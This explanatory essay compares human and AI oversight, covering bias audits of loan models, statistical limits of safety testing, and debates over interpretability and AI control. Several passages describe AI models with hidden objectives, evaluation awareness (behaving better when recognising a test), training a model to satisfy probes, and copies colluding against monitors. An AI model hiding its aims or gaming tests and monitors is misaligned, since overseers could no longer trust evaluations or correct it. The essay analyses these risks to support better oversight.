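Many controls on what people do don't depend on knowing what happens in their brains. The state lets people drive for decades after an examiner watches them drive for less than an hour. New doctors pass examinations and spend years treating patients under supervision. A bank might require a manager to sign any large loan that a new officer approves, and it keeps a file on each application so that someone can investigate a complaint later. If the officer breaks the law, the bank may have to pay compensation and she may lose her job.

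Criminal courts go further and draw conclusions about the mind itself. To convict someone of murder, a jury generally has to find a particular state of mind, such as an intention to kill. Jurors cannot observe an intention, so they infer it from conduct, such as buying poison the day before, insuring the victim's life and lying to the police. Under the English Criminal Justice Act 1967, jurors must consider all the evidence and need not conclude that a defendant intended a result merely because it was the natural and probable consequence of what he did.

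These methods are much weaker against hidden motives in routine decisions. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) points out that people accused of discrimination may lie, or may not know that they discriminated. Statistics can expose a pattern without proving that any one decision was discriminatory. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a Black man sentenced to death in Georgia for killing a white police officer cited evidence that death sentences were more common when the defendant was Black and the victim white. The US Supreme Court rejected his claim because he had not proved discrimination in his own case. Societies do govern people by their behaviour, but a good deal of misconduct goes undetected.

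### What the human precedent depends on

Much of the evidence in a driving test comes from shared biology. The examiner doesn't check whether the learner can tell a child from a plastic bag, because the learner has human eyes and a human brain, and everyone knows roughly what those can do. Jurors rely on the same knowledge when they ask why anyone would buy poison. An AI system doesn't share this biology, so testers have to check things that an examiner takes for granted in a person. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) imagine a security system that flags an unarmed person as a threat because of some quirk in its training, an error that its users might have had no way to predict. Testers can check a loan network with twenty inputs fairly thoroughly, but a chatbot that accepts any text is much harder to check.

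A *long track record* helps too. A network can build a longer one than a person can, since a bank could run it alongside its loan officers for a year, without acting on its answers, and collect more decisions than an officer makes in a career. But the record applies only to the version of the network that was tested. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested fourteen language models on 24,024 pairs of fictitious job candidates who differed only in having a typically Black or typically White name. The one model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, chose White-named candidates for a phone interview 2.12 percentage points more often. Of the thirteen models released from 2024 onwards, nine favoured Black-named candidates, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear difference. An employer who had corrected for the older model's bias and kept that correction after upgrading could have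 added to a newer model's bias in the other direction.

That problem arises because AI systems lack one continuous identity. A doctor who loses her licence is still the same person next year, but a supplier can replace the model behind a product overnight and keep the product's name, or run thousands of copies at once under different instructions. A regulator could restore some continuity by approving one exact version and requiring new tests after any significant change. That would suit a loan network that the bank updates once a year better than web search or online advertising systems, which, as Kleinberg and colleagues note, may be retrained so often that nobody stores enough information to reconstruct an earlier version.

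There are also *limits on what one person can do*. A loan officer who dislikes young applicants can refuse perhaps a few hundred of them a year, while a network with the same tendency may refuse them at every branch. Supervisors may not catch this in time. Wood and Rebera observe that no human is fast enough to intervene in high-frequency trading, and that people who oversee machines may trust them too readily. AI does not meet this condition by default, but a government can impose limits. It could require an officer's signature on larger loans, or let the bank use the network in only one region at first. Such limits are harder to set for a system that can do many jobs and act on its own, which is one reason some people think behaviour-based oversight will not be enough for the most capable systems.

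### Punishing the developer instead

The remaining condition is *fear of sanctions*. Neither a loan network nor a pill shows any sign of it, so drug law threatens the manufacturer instead. Kleinberg and colleagues similarly argue that a large part of regulating algorithms is regulating the people who choose the training data, the inputs and the outcome that the system predicts.

Courts have begun to consider such cases. According to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that Workday, whose software screens job applicants for most of the largest US companies, must face claims that it discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The ruling does not establish that the software discriminated.

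A driver who fears losing her licence may slow down as she approaches a school. The threat of a penalty influences a developer earlier, when the company decides how much to test, which faults to fix and whether to release the product. It does not restrain the system while the system is running. If the company cannot find a fault by testing, it can respond to the threat only by restricting the system or keeping it off the market.

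The threat also needs a clear target. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate over who should answer when a government uses AI: the official who relied on the output, the agency that introduced the system, or the company that built it. Without a rule, each can blame the others. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run a copy, and the developer cannot recall it.

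The size of the possible damage also matters. A company worth $1 billion can lose no more than that, whether its system causes $2 billion of damage or $50 billion. Compulsory insurance would cover more of the damage, but only up to the amount insured. So sanctions on developers and users can replace sanctions on the system fairly well for loan scoring, where each mistake does limited damage and someone can trace it. They are a poor substitute where a single failure could do more damage than anyone could pay for.

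### Where AI is easier to govern than people

A test of one copy of a network applies to every copy with the same weights, settings and instructions, whereas a test of one doctor reveals little about other doctors. The drawback is that all the copies have the same faults, so a second copy can't provide an independent check on the first.

Testers can also put the same case to a network as often as they like, without it getting tired or remembering the last attempt. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) warn in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* that some language models vary their answers even on the setting meant to remove randomness. Testers need to ask those models each question several times and measure how much the answers vary when the question stays the same.

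A bank can keep far more complete records of the network's decisions, storing every input and output and each time an officer overrode it. It won't necessarily do so, and Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require companies to keep the training data and other components of a system for inspection. They compare this with a US law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, which made firms record every transaction in a $400 trillion market for financial contracts called swaps. They warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect.

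Faults are also easier to correct in an AI system than in a person. If a loan officer discriminates, the bank can send her on a course, but it will struggle to tell whether it worked. Engineers can retrain a network, repeat the test it failed, and install the new version at every branch. They also need to repeat the other tests, because retraining may have changed something else. The tests need to resemble real use. *AgentFairBench* (2026) cites an experiment by Karvonen and Marks in which instructions against bias reduced hiring disparities in simple tests but stopped working once the researchers added realistic detail.

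### Ten thousand loan applications, run twice

Kleinberg and colleagues argue that proving discrimination should be easier when an algorithm makes the decision. They rely on the kind of test an auditor could run on the bail model. They mostly discuss hiring, but the test works just as well for the bank's network.

Suppose an auditor takes 10,000 old loan applications and runs each one twice, once with the applicant recorded as a man and once as a woman. Everything else stays the same. The results, invented for this example, are:

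| | Approved as a woman | Refused as a woman |
|---|---|---|
| **Approved as a man** | 6,200 | 290 |
| **Refused as a man** | 120 | 3,390 |

The network approves 6,490 applications from "men" and 6,320 from "women", or 64.9% against 63.2%. The gap is 1.7 percentage points.

To see whether chance could explain the gap, the auditor needs only the 410 applications that got different answers. If the network had no tendency to favour either sex, these would split about evenly, with roughly 205 each way. Gao and colleagues use a standard formula, McNemar's test, to measure how far such a split is from even. With b for the applications approved only as a man and c for those approved only as a woman, it gives:

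(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (170 − 1)² / 410 ≈ 69.7

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only about one time in twenty, and it would almost never produce 69.7.

The 1.7-point gap understates how much sex mattered. If 205 applications had been approved only when the applicant was a man and another 205 only when the applicant was a woman, the approval rates would have been identical, but 410 decisions would still have depended on sex. An auditor who compared only the overall rates would have missed this.

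The test also produces evidence about individuals, which McCleskey could not get. If the network always gives the same answer to the same input, the auditor can pick out the real women among the 290 and tell each of them that the network would have approved her had the form said "male". The bank can then reconsider her application.

Like the bail judge, a human lender could not take this test. At 20 minutes for each application, 20,000 decisions would take one officer more than three years of full-time work. She would soon notice that the applications came in pairs, and her standards might shift over that time. Asking her how she would have treated a woman's application had it come from a man would not replace the test, because she may not know. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions (2025)* acknowledges that investigators can examine human decision-makers through sworn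 statements, testimony and tests for bias, but says this is almost certainly more expensive than examining a model.

Researchers usually test human employers for discrimination by sending them fictitious applications. Gao and colleagues describe an experiment with about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies, in which applicants with White-sounding names got a reply 1.6 percentage points more often. This result is good evidence about the companies as a group, but it cannot show which real applicant lost an interview because of her name.

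Changing one attribute will not catch every kind of discrimination, since a network that is not given the applicant's sex may still infer it, much as the bail model could infer ethnicity from an address. Reading a system's rules may not reveal discrimination either. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a benefits system that rejects anyone who has been out of work for more than six months. The rule is clear and looks neutral, but it may exclude women on maternity leave. Testing outcomes is therefore useful even when the mechanism is fully known.

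One way to do that is to compare the bank's profits from different groups. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending (2025)*, an audit of a financial technology company, compared the rates of return on its loans. If loans to women earned more than loans to men, that would suggest the lender charged women more than their risk justified. To make this comparison, a regulator needs only the borrowers' demographic details and the payments on each loan. The method is limited because it examines the price of loans but not decisions to refuse them.

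The attribute test can also flag the fairer of two networks. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a firm that predicts its salespeople's future sales from their past sales and their managers' ratings. The ratings are informative for men, but the managers give every woman the lowest possible score. A network that isn't given each person's sex has to treat all ratings alike, so it underestimates the women. A network that is given this information can learn to ignore the ratings for women. If an auditor changed only the recorded sex, only the fairer network's predictions would change, so someone still has to judge whether the effect of sex is justified. The law may also rule out the fairer network. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* found that taking race and gender into account could narrow the gap in returns, but that US law would not permit it.

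Researchers already run attribute tests on language models. Vohra and Ravikiran sent five current models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and emergency medical care, changing the names on otherwise identical applications. They found no statistically reliable difference between racial groups in any of their 36 planned comparisons, though the tests for lending and medical care could have missed a small difference when the models ranked applicants side by side.

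A model may give fair answers while its internal activity still carries traces of race. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, ran 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications and found no racial bias in the decisions, but they could reverse many of those decisions by artificially strengthening the traces. A language model may also recognise that it is being tested. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models what the undisguised comparisons had been for, the models described them as fairness or bias tests 89% of the time. The figure fell to 2% when the researchers disguised the comparison by varying the quality of the applications. The bank's network could not recognise a test, because nothing in its row of numbers distinguishes a test application from a real one.

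## The case that behaviour is not enough for the most capable systems

A language model that recognises a test could behave better for an auditor than for a customer. The most capable models also make plans, use software and work through long tasks on their own. Critics of behaviour-based oversight worry that such a system could have a *hidden objective*, an aim it pursues but does not reveal in tests. Most of them do not object to testing loan networks. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, a position paper published in May, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) say that tests are often adequate for bias and other moderate risks.

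### Claims that tests can and cannot support

Seth and Sankarapu sort safety claims by the evidence that could support them. Testers can check the claim "Approval rates for men and women differ by less than two points" by counting. They can show that a model can write working malware by getting it to do so once. Neither check requires looking inside the model. But such tests cannot confirm the claim "This model has no hidden objective", because a model that hides an objective throughout testing produces the same results as a model that never had one. Running more tests of the same kind does not help tell the two apart.

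Claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability can have the same problem. If testers fail to get a model to write malware, they may have prompted it poorly, or the model may have held back.

The paper compares these limits with what governments ask for. Its list has 17 entries for laws, codes and guidelines from 13 jurisdictions, and four for comparison, including a Californian bill that the governor vetoed. For nearly every entry, Seth and Sankarapu asked what access to a model outsiders would need to verify the claims involved, and what access they usually get. They judged that none of the instruments could be fully verified under present conditions. Singapore's testing scheme, AI Verify, came closest, because it mostly concerns things that tests can measure. California's SB-53, a 2025 law on the most capable models, got the worst rating. It has developers report on catastrophic risks,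 using their own tests and documents as evidence.

This survey is weaker than the reasoning behind it. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 entries against the legal text. They also say SB-53 has no civil penalties, but the act allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Many of these instruments require a developer only to document how it manages a risk, not to prove that the risk is absent. Seth and Sankarapu concede that this gap may be partly deliberate, since regulators in other fields also accept a documented process where proof is unattainable. Even so, a company could comply with most of these rules without anyone outside it being able to find out whether its model had a hidden objective.

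### What 3,000 clean trials permit

Tests have a limit even when the system is hiding nothing. Suppose testers give a chatbot 3,000 tasks and it does nothing dangerous. If it fails each task with probability p, and the tasks are independent, the chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident, the testers look for the failure rate at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

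(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 3,000 clean trials, the testers can say that the failure rate is probably no higher than one in a thousand. If people use the chatbot ten million times a day, that rate would allow up to 10,000 failures a day. The true number may be much lower, or zero, but 3,000 trials are too few to show that. To lower the limit to one failure a day, the testers would need 30 million clean trials, which equals three days of use.

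How much this matters depends on how harmful the failure is. A company can tolerate 10,000 rude replies a day while it works on a fix, but not 10,000 usable recipes for a nerve agent.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and that they resemble real use. If the 3,000 tasks are rewordings of 50 basic ones, the testers may have little more than 50 trials' worth of evidence, and the limit rises to about 6%. Some real users deliberately search for wording that gets past the safeguards, so real requests are nothing like a random sample. The second assumption also fails if a model can tell that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness, and behaves well whenever it does. The testers then learn its failure rate only in situations that it recognises as tests, however many trials they run.

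### How much a pass should reassure anyone

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the value of a pass. Suppose that experts put the chance that a new model has a hidden objective at 10%, and that 98% of sound models pass a certain test. Imagine 1,000 such models. About 900 are sound, and 882 of those pass. If models with a hidden objective pass 20% of the time, 20 of the other 100 pass too. So 902 models pass, and 20 of them have a hidden objective:

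(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.98) = 0.020 / 0.902 ≈ 2.2%

A pass has cut the risk from 10% to about 2%. But the result depends heavily on how well the models with a hidden objective do:

| Share of models with a hidden objective that pass | Chance of a hidden objective after a pass |
|---|---|
| 20% | 2.2% |
| 50% | 5.4% |
| 90% | 9.3% |
| 98% | 10.0% |

If models with hidden objectives pass the test as often as sound models do, the test gives no evidence about hidden objectives, however often it is repeated. A hundred tests like the one in the bottom row would leave the risk at 10%, while a second, independent test like the one in the top row would lower it to about 0.5%.

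So Altman's assurance that OpenAI's models are "extremely well characterized" needs an accompanying figure from the left-hand column. Researchers can estimate one by training hidden objectives into some models and counting how many the tests catch. The estimate will be rough, because a planted objective may be easier or harder to find than one that arose by accident.

The 10% figure is invented, and people disagree widely about what should replace it. A fairly good test will not reassure someone who thinks hidden objectives are likely, while someone who thinks they hardly ever arise will be comfortable even if the test is worthless.

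The comparison with medicines is weak here because a pill cannot behave better during a trial than it does afterwards. When defenders of testing cite aviation and medical devices, Seth and Sankarapu reply that regulators in those fields know a good deal about how products fail, and that physics or chemistry limits what the products can do.

### A proposal to add internal evidence

Seth and Sankarapu want outside evaluators, who already test some models before release by agreement with the developers, to examine the models' internal activity as well. Take a developer who claims that a model refuses to help with biological weapons. Besides counting refusals, the developer would supply three things:

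- a *linear probe*, a simple formula that reads the model's internal activity and predicts whether a request is of the dangerous kind;
- an experiment that alters parts of that activity to find out which ones the refusals depend on;
- a comparison with the model as it was before safety training, to show that the training produced the pattern.

An independent checker would repeat the work on a secure computer that keeps the model's weights secret. The pass marks would be fixed in advance, and the checker would publish the result even if the claim failed.

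The paper cites an experiment in which probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. If a check on a whole model did as well as the lower figure, a pass would reduce a 10% risk of deception to about 0.6%. That assumption is doubtful, because the experiment tested single responses in scenarios that researchers had set up, and Seth and Sankarapu warn that a developer could train a model to satisfy a probe. They think the strongest objection to their plan is that internal evidence could also give false comfort, and they ask for three kinds of evidence because any one of them could mislead.

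The plan also doesn't fully address the problem that prompted it. It covers only claims that a model reliably does a particular thing in a particular setting, such as refusing to help with weapons. That apparently excludes the claim that a model has no hidden objective. Although Seth and Sankarapu think some of the work is feasible now on models with 7 to 70 billion weights, they call the full procedure "aspirational" for models with more than 405 billion, which include the most capable systems.

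Both work at Lexsi Labs, which has a commercial interest in the subject. CRN Asia's *Aurionpro unveils AurionAI* describes the lab as the research and governance backbone of an AI platform for banks, sold partly on its interpretability. The lab was formerly called AryaXAI Alignment Labs, according to JM Financial Services' *Lexsi Labs by Aurionpro launches Orion-MSP and TabTune* (2025). AryaXAI is a product for explaining AI decisions, and SiliconIndia's *Aurionpro's Arya.ai Unveils AryaXAI to Enhance AI Transparency and Safety* quotes Sankarapu promoting it as chief executive of the company that makes it. In their earlier paper *Interpretability as Alignment*, Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) foresaw markets for AI assurance and certification built on interpretability.

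None of this affects the arithmetic above, but it is a reason to look elsewhere for an assessment of how well the tools work. Seth and Sankarapu themselves, however, say that the tools are immature and ask only for a voluntary trial.

### Amodei's race

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made a more prominent appeal in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025. He argued that training could unintentionally give a system a tendency to deceive people or seek power. Testers can look for such a tendency by talking to the system, and Anthropic does. But he compared this to asking someone whether he is a terrorist, since the answer may be informative but nobody should rely on it.

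Amodei also admitted that he knew of no solid evidence that these tendencies had arisen in real use. He sympathised both with people who found the theoretical case for them compelling and with people who found it laughable. Interpretability could show which group was right, because researchers might catch a model planning a deception. That is a reason to fund the research even if one puts the risk well below 10%.

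Amodei wants an "MRI for AI", a check-up with a high probability of finding a wide range of faults, including dishonesty and weaknesses that users could exploit. He wants developers to keep the scan out of training, much as an exam paper is kept from candidates, because engineers who adjusted a model until its scan looked clean might only be teaching it to produce clean scans.

Amodei bet that such scans would exist within five to ten years. He also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, so by his own estimates such AI might arrive years before the scans needed to check it. Anthropic aimed to be able to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. Amodei opposed making scans compulsory at that stage, because nobody yet knew what a law should require. He wanted companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they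 use interpretability. He also wanted the United States to restrict chip exports to China, which he hoped would give democracies a lead of a year or two, part of which they could use to work on interpretability.

Amodei called it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such powerful systems work, but he did not propose waiting until it understood them. He also acknowledged that Anthropic stood to gain from interpretability, which it planned to use commercially in industries that especially value explanations. He returned to the dangers of AI at far greater length in a January 2026 essay. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

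### Could interpretability miss deception too?

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once believed that interpretability was the only realistic way to make highly reliable safeguards. Soon after Amodei's essay appeared, he explained, speaking for himself and not his employer, why he no longer believed this. He agreed that a deceptive model could fake good behaviour, but he thought that people who stress this were judging interpretability too leniently, since it has comparable problems. Its tools miss some of what a model is doing and misdescribe some of the rest, and researchers have no known correct answers to check their interpretations against. Ruling out deception means proving a negative, and Nanda asked whether understanding 90% of a model would be enough for that, or 99%, or 99.99%. A clever model might also learn to arrange its internal activity so that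 the tools cannot read it.

The table above applies to internal tests as much as to behavioural ones. An unknown share of models with a hidden objective would pass an internal test. Nanda is more hopeful about using interpretability to show that a model is deceptive than to show that it isn't.

He doubts that any current line of research will yield highly reliable checks on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, so he would combine many imperfect checks rather than rely on behavioural tests alone. Developers could use probes that need little computing power, have another model read the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers), question many copies of a model that cannot confer, and stage fake opportunities to misbehave. Combining checks helps less if they miss the same models. Two checks that each miss 20% of models with a hidden objective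 would together miss only 4% if their mistakes are unrelated, but still 20% if the same trick fools both.

His team has accordingly moved from trying to understand models completely to work that it can validate on today's models, as Nanda (2025) described in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. He cited Anthropic research on evaluation awareness in which a simple way of altering a model's internal activity worked better than complex methods. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he called himself "a big convert to probes" and said that people could be "pretty confident" that a system was not sabotaging them if they got the early stages right.

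Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, doubts that researchers will ever find a mechanism in AI models that people can follow. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay for AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) compare these models with the weather, which no meteorologist predicts by tracing molecules, and with minds. A driver often can't say why she chose one parking space over the one beside it, because too many small influences affected the choice. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, far more than the paragraph or so of explanation a person can keep in mind. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, they argue, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model. A summary has to leave out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

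They describe the practical returns from more than a decade of this research as "roughly nonexistent". One of their examples is a leading technique that did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. DeepMind's researchers then gave it less priority. But three months later, Potts (2025) wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that the number of success stories was rising fast.

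The argument about length is a good objection to summarising a whole model, but a weaker one to answering a single narrow question. A radiologist can find a tumour without an account of every cell in the body, and a probe that detected deception would be useful even if we didn't understand the rest of the model.

Hendrycks and Hiscott would probably agree, because they also want to look inside AI systems. They favour *representation engineering*, an approach Hendrycks helped to develop, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons instead of tracing individual neurons and circuits. Seth and Sankarapu cite the original paper on this approach as a source for their probes. The two papers are closer on this point than their titles suggest, and neither gives much support to a regulator who wants to rely on outputs alone.

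### Refusing to build what nobody understands

If neither behavioural tests nor interpretability can rule out a hidden objective, one response is not to build the most capable systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend this response in their book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies. They argue that training produces systems with aims that nobody chose and nobody can read. They also argue that a system far more capable than people, with aims that conflict with theirs, could kill everyone, and there would be no second attempt. They think that nobody could withdraw a superhuman AI the way Merck stopped selling Vioxx after the heart attacks came to light, so they want an international halt to its development.

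The House of Lords committee took a milder position, objecting only to the deployment of systems that could not explain their decisions. A ban on deployment is enough for systems that decide on bail or loans, because they affect nobody until they are deployed. It may not be enough for a system that deceives its developers, which could do harm during training and testing.

The evidence has to be stronger when more is at stake. A 2% chance of a hidden objective might be acceptable in a chatbot that can only answer questions about train times, but few people would accept a 2% chance of an irreversible catastrophe. Zerilli and colleagues could agree, since they too tie the standard to the stakes.

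But a lack of understanding can't justify a ban by itself, because the same argument would have kept lithium from patients. Supporters of a ban need to limit it to systems whose failures would be irreversible, and to say who decides which systems those are and how much understanding would be enough to lift the ban. If Nanda is right about current research, a ban that lasted until people had highly reliable checks could last a very long time. He does not treat that as absurd, and lists not building superintelligence as one of three options. The others are to rely on earlier AI systems to find better methods, or to go ahead without fully reliable safeguards and "roll the dice".

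Amodei objects that a halt would not happen. He thinks AI's economic value makes even a slowdown among companies in democratic countries barely possible, and that rivalry with China would rule one out if the two sides were level. His prediction about companies and governments may be right, but it is no reason to think the systems will be safe.

### People who hide their aims

People hide their aims too, and societies do not respond by banning people. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985 and passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991. A polygraph records signs such as pulse, breathing and sweating, so it is a crude attempt to get evidence from inside a person, and in his case it gave false reassurance. Investigators caught him in 1994 with the help of evidence from his behaviour outside the tests, above all that he was spending far more than his salary.

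The Ames case is awkward for both sides. It shows that passing a test is weak evidence when the person taking it has reason to deceive, but also that an attempt to look inside someone can fail where watching their ordinary conduct succeeds. But the investigation took years, and in the meantime the Soviet Union executed several of the agents Ames had betrayed.

Intelligence agencies can tolerate imperfect tests because they know from long experience that few officers turn out to be spies. If one officer in 10,000 is a spy, an officer who passes a worthless test still has only a one in 10,000 chance of being one. Nobody has a comparable figure for a new kind of AI model. Ames also worked among loyal colleagues, some of whom investigated him, whereas copies of a model set to watch one another would probably share any hidden objective.

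Agencies also limit what any one officer can see. Some AI researchers are developing an equivalent, called *AI control*. It uses restrictions meant to prevent serious harm even if a model has a hidden objective, such as a separate model that reviews its actions or a human who must approve the risky ones. Seth and Sankarapu welcome this as a complement to internal evidence, but point out that it protects people only as long as the restrictions hold. Testers can check this without knowing the model's aims by telling it to try as hard as it can to get round the restrictions, although a model that was hiding something might not try its hardest.

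## What neuroscience can and cannot explain about brains

Unlike the polygraph tests that Aldrich Ames passed, neuroscience methods can measure the brain directly. In a living person, however, neuroscientists have to choose between measuring the whole brain at low resolution and measuring a tiny part of it in detail.

A human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, cells that signal with brief electrical pulses called *spikes*. A spike travels along a fibre to junctions called *synapses*, where it makes other neurons more or less likely to fire. To trace a loan officer's refusal neuron by neuron, researchers would need to know which of her neurons connect, how strongly, and when each one fired. They cannot find out any of this for a whole human brain.

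### What researchers can measure in people and in animals

The main methods differ in what they detect and how finely. The figures are typical ones, and specialised equipment can do better.

| Method | What it detects | Detail in space | Detail in time | Used on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional MRI | Oxygen in the blood | Cubes about 3 mm wide | Seconds | People and animals |
| EEG | Voltages on the scalp | Centimetres | Milliseconds | People and animals |
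| Implanted electrodes | Spikes | Single neurons | Under a millisecond | Animals and some patients |
| Two-photon imaging | Light from genetically altered neurons | Single neurons, often thousands at once | Fractions of a second | Animals |
| Electron microscopy | Wiring | Single synapses | None, because the tissue is dead | Animals and small pieces of human tissue |

Functional MRI scans the whole brain without surgery. It relies on the extra blood that flows to active neurons, and this flow peaks about five seconds after they fire. Each cube in the scan holds hundreds of thousands of neurons. If half of them fire before a "yes" and the other half before a "no", the cube may look the same whichever answer the person gives. EEG is fast enough to follow a decision as it happens, but the skull smears the signals, so researchers can tell only roughly where they came from.

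Recording single neurons in a person requires putting electrodes into the brain. Surgeons do this for medical reasons, such as finding where a patient's epileptic seizures start, and some patients agree to take part in experiments while the electrodes are in place. The patient's illness determines where the electrodes go, and even a few hundred neurons are a tiny sample of the brain's 86 billion.

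In animals, researchers can alter genes so that neurons light up when they fire. They can also add genes that let light switch chosen neurons on or off, a technique called *optogenetics*. Recordings alone show only that a neuron's activity accompanies a behaviour, so researchers switch the neuron off to test whether the behaviour depends on it. Doctors can stimulate human brains with magnetic pulses or implanted electrodes, but each pulse affects large numbers of neurons at once.

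### How a fly keeps track of its heading

Neuroscientists understand some parts of the nervous system very well. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley used a short set of equations to explain how charged atoms crossing the membrane of a squid's nerve fibre produce an electrical spike. Researchers also know a good deal about how eyes and ears turn light and sound into spikes, and about some reflexes. One of the best examples of a complete explanation is that of the fruit fly's compass, a ring of neurons that tracks which way the fly is facing, even in the dark.

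*Compass neurons* have branches in a doughnut-shaped structure near the centre of the fly's brain. At any moment, the neurons in one part of the ring are active and the rest are fairly quiet. The position of this "bump" of activity represents the fly's heading. Turner-Evans, Wegener and colleagues (2017), in *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit*, worked out how the bump moves when the fly turns:

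1. Compass neurons with similar headings excite one another, while inhibition keeps the rest of the ring quiet. This maintains a single bump, even when the fly can see nothing.
2. The compass neurons also send signals to another structure, the bridge, which has a left and a right half. A copy of the bump appears in each half.
3. *Shift neurons* in the bridge receive these copies. Those in the left half become more active when the fly turns left, and those in the right half when it turns right.
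4. The shift neurons send signals back to the ring, slightly out of line with where the copies came from. Signals from the left half arrive a little clockwise of the bump, and signals from the right half a little anticlockwise.
5. When the fly turns left, the signals from the left half are stronger and pull the bump clockwise. When the fly stops turning, the two sides balance and the bump stays where it is.

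The bump moves in the opposite direction to the turn for the same reason that a compass needle seems to swing clockwise when the hiker holding it turns left.

To check this account, the researchers held flies' heads still and let the flies walk on a floating ball in the dark. In ten flies, the difference in activity between the left and right shift neurons followed the fly's turning speed, with an average correlation of 0.65. The researchers also used a heat-sensitive mutation to block the shift neurons' output, and found that the compass neurons' activity depended on that output. So they know what the activity represents and how the wiring moves it, and they can predict what will happen if they interfere.

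The ring has surprisingly few neurons for this job. In theory, a small ring should have a few favourite headings, and the bump should slide towards the nearest one whenever the fly stands still. Noorman, Hulse and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, saw no sign of this in their recordings, and the bump sometimes stayed put for several seconds. To explain how that was possible, they built a model in which the connection between two neurons depends on the angle between their preferred headings, θⱼ and θₖ:

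W = J_I + J_E cos(θⱼ − θₖ)

J_I is negative and inhibits the whole ring. J_E sets how strongly neurons with similar headings excite each other. In a ring of six neurons, the bump could rest at any heading if J_E was exactly 2.4, 4 or 12. At 3 or 6, it drifted towards a few fixed headings. The same neurons were connected in every case, so a diagram of which neurons connect would not have shown which rings could hold the bump at any heading.

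Mammals also have neurons that track heading, but Noorman and colleagues noted in 2024 that nobody had been able to measure how those neurons connect to one another. Researchers are much further from explaining in similar detail how a person decides whether to grant a loan.

### Maps of the wiring

A *connectome* is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. To make one, researchers cut a brain into extremely thin slices, photograph them with an electron microscope and use software to trace each neuron from one image to the next. People then correct the software's mistakes.

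In April 2025, a team published a map of one cubic millimetre of mouse brain, from an area that handles vision. According to NIH's *Scientists map unprecedented detail of connections and visual perception* (2025), the sample contains more than 200,000 cells and 524 million synapses, and more than 150 scientists worked on the project over seven years. Before slicing the tissue, the team recorded how its neurons responded to video clips, so the map combines wiring with activity. A mouse brain is roughly 500 cubic millimetres, so the map covers about 0.2% of it. Many of the fibres in the sample lead to or from unmapped parts of the brain.

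In September 2026 researchers published the connectome, a map of neurons and their connections, of a male fruit fly's entire central nervous system, including the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) reports that the map contains 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types and took 44 years of human labour. At that rate, mapping the human brain's 86 billion neurons would take about 23 million years of labour. Better software will reduce this figure, but Januszewski and Jain, who worked on the fly map at Google, say in *A connectomics milestone* (2026) that mapping a human brain is not yet possible.

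Even the "complete" fly map has gaps. The preprint *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 18% of the synaptic sites the software marked were wrong and that it missed about 19% of the real ones. The software detected 312 million connections, but only 40.1% of them joined two neurons that people had checked. That is 125 million, the number Januszewski and Jain give for the finished map. Most of the others end on fragments that nobody has attached to a neuron. The researchers consider these results at least as good as those of earlier maps, and they have probably found nearly every neuron.

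The map has already helped to explain why male and female flies respond differently to the same sight or smell. Sensory and motor neurons are largely the same in both sexes. The differences are concentrated in the regions between them, which are involved in decisions. Some neurons there exist in only one sex, and others exist in both but take a different form in each. These neurons redirect the signals. They make up just under 5% of the neurons in the male brain, but they connect so widely that 12% of its neurons show differences in wiring.

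For most behaviours, the map is a starting point. In Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*, Inês de Haan Vicente, who helped trace the fly's taste circuits, calls the map a "hypothesis-generation tool". Researchers can use it to choose which neurons to switch off next, but they still have to do the experiment.

### What a wiring map leaves out

A connectome records how many synapses join two neurons. As the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault notes in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), it doesn't record how strong each synapse is, how long a signal takes to cross it, or the electrical properties of each neuron, such as how much input it needs before it fires. Researchers often use the number of synapses as a stand-in for strength, but ten weak synapses may have less effect than two strong ones.

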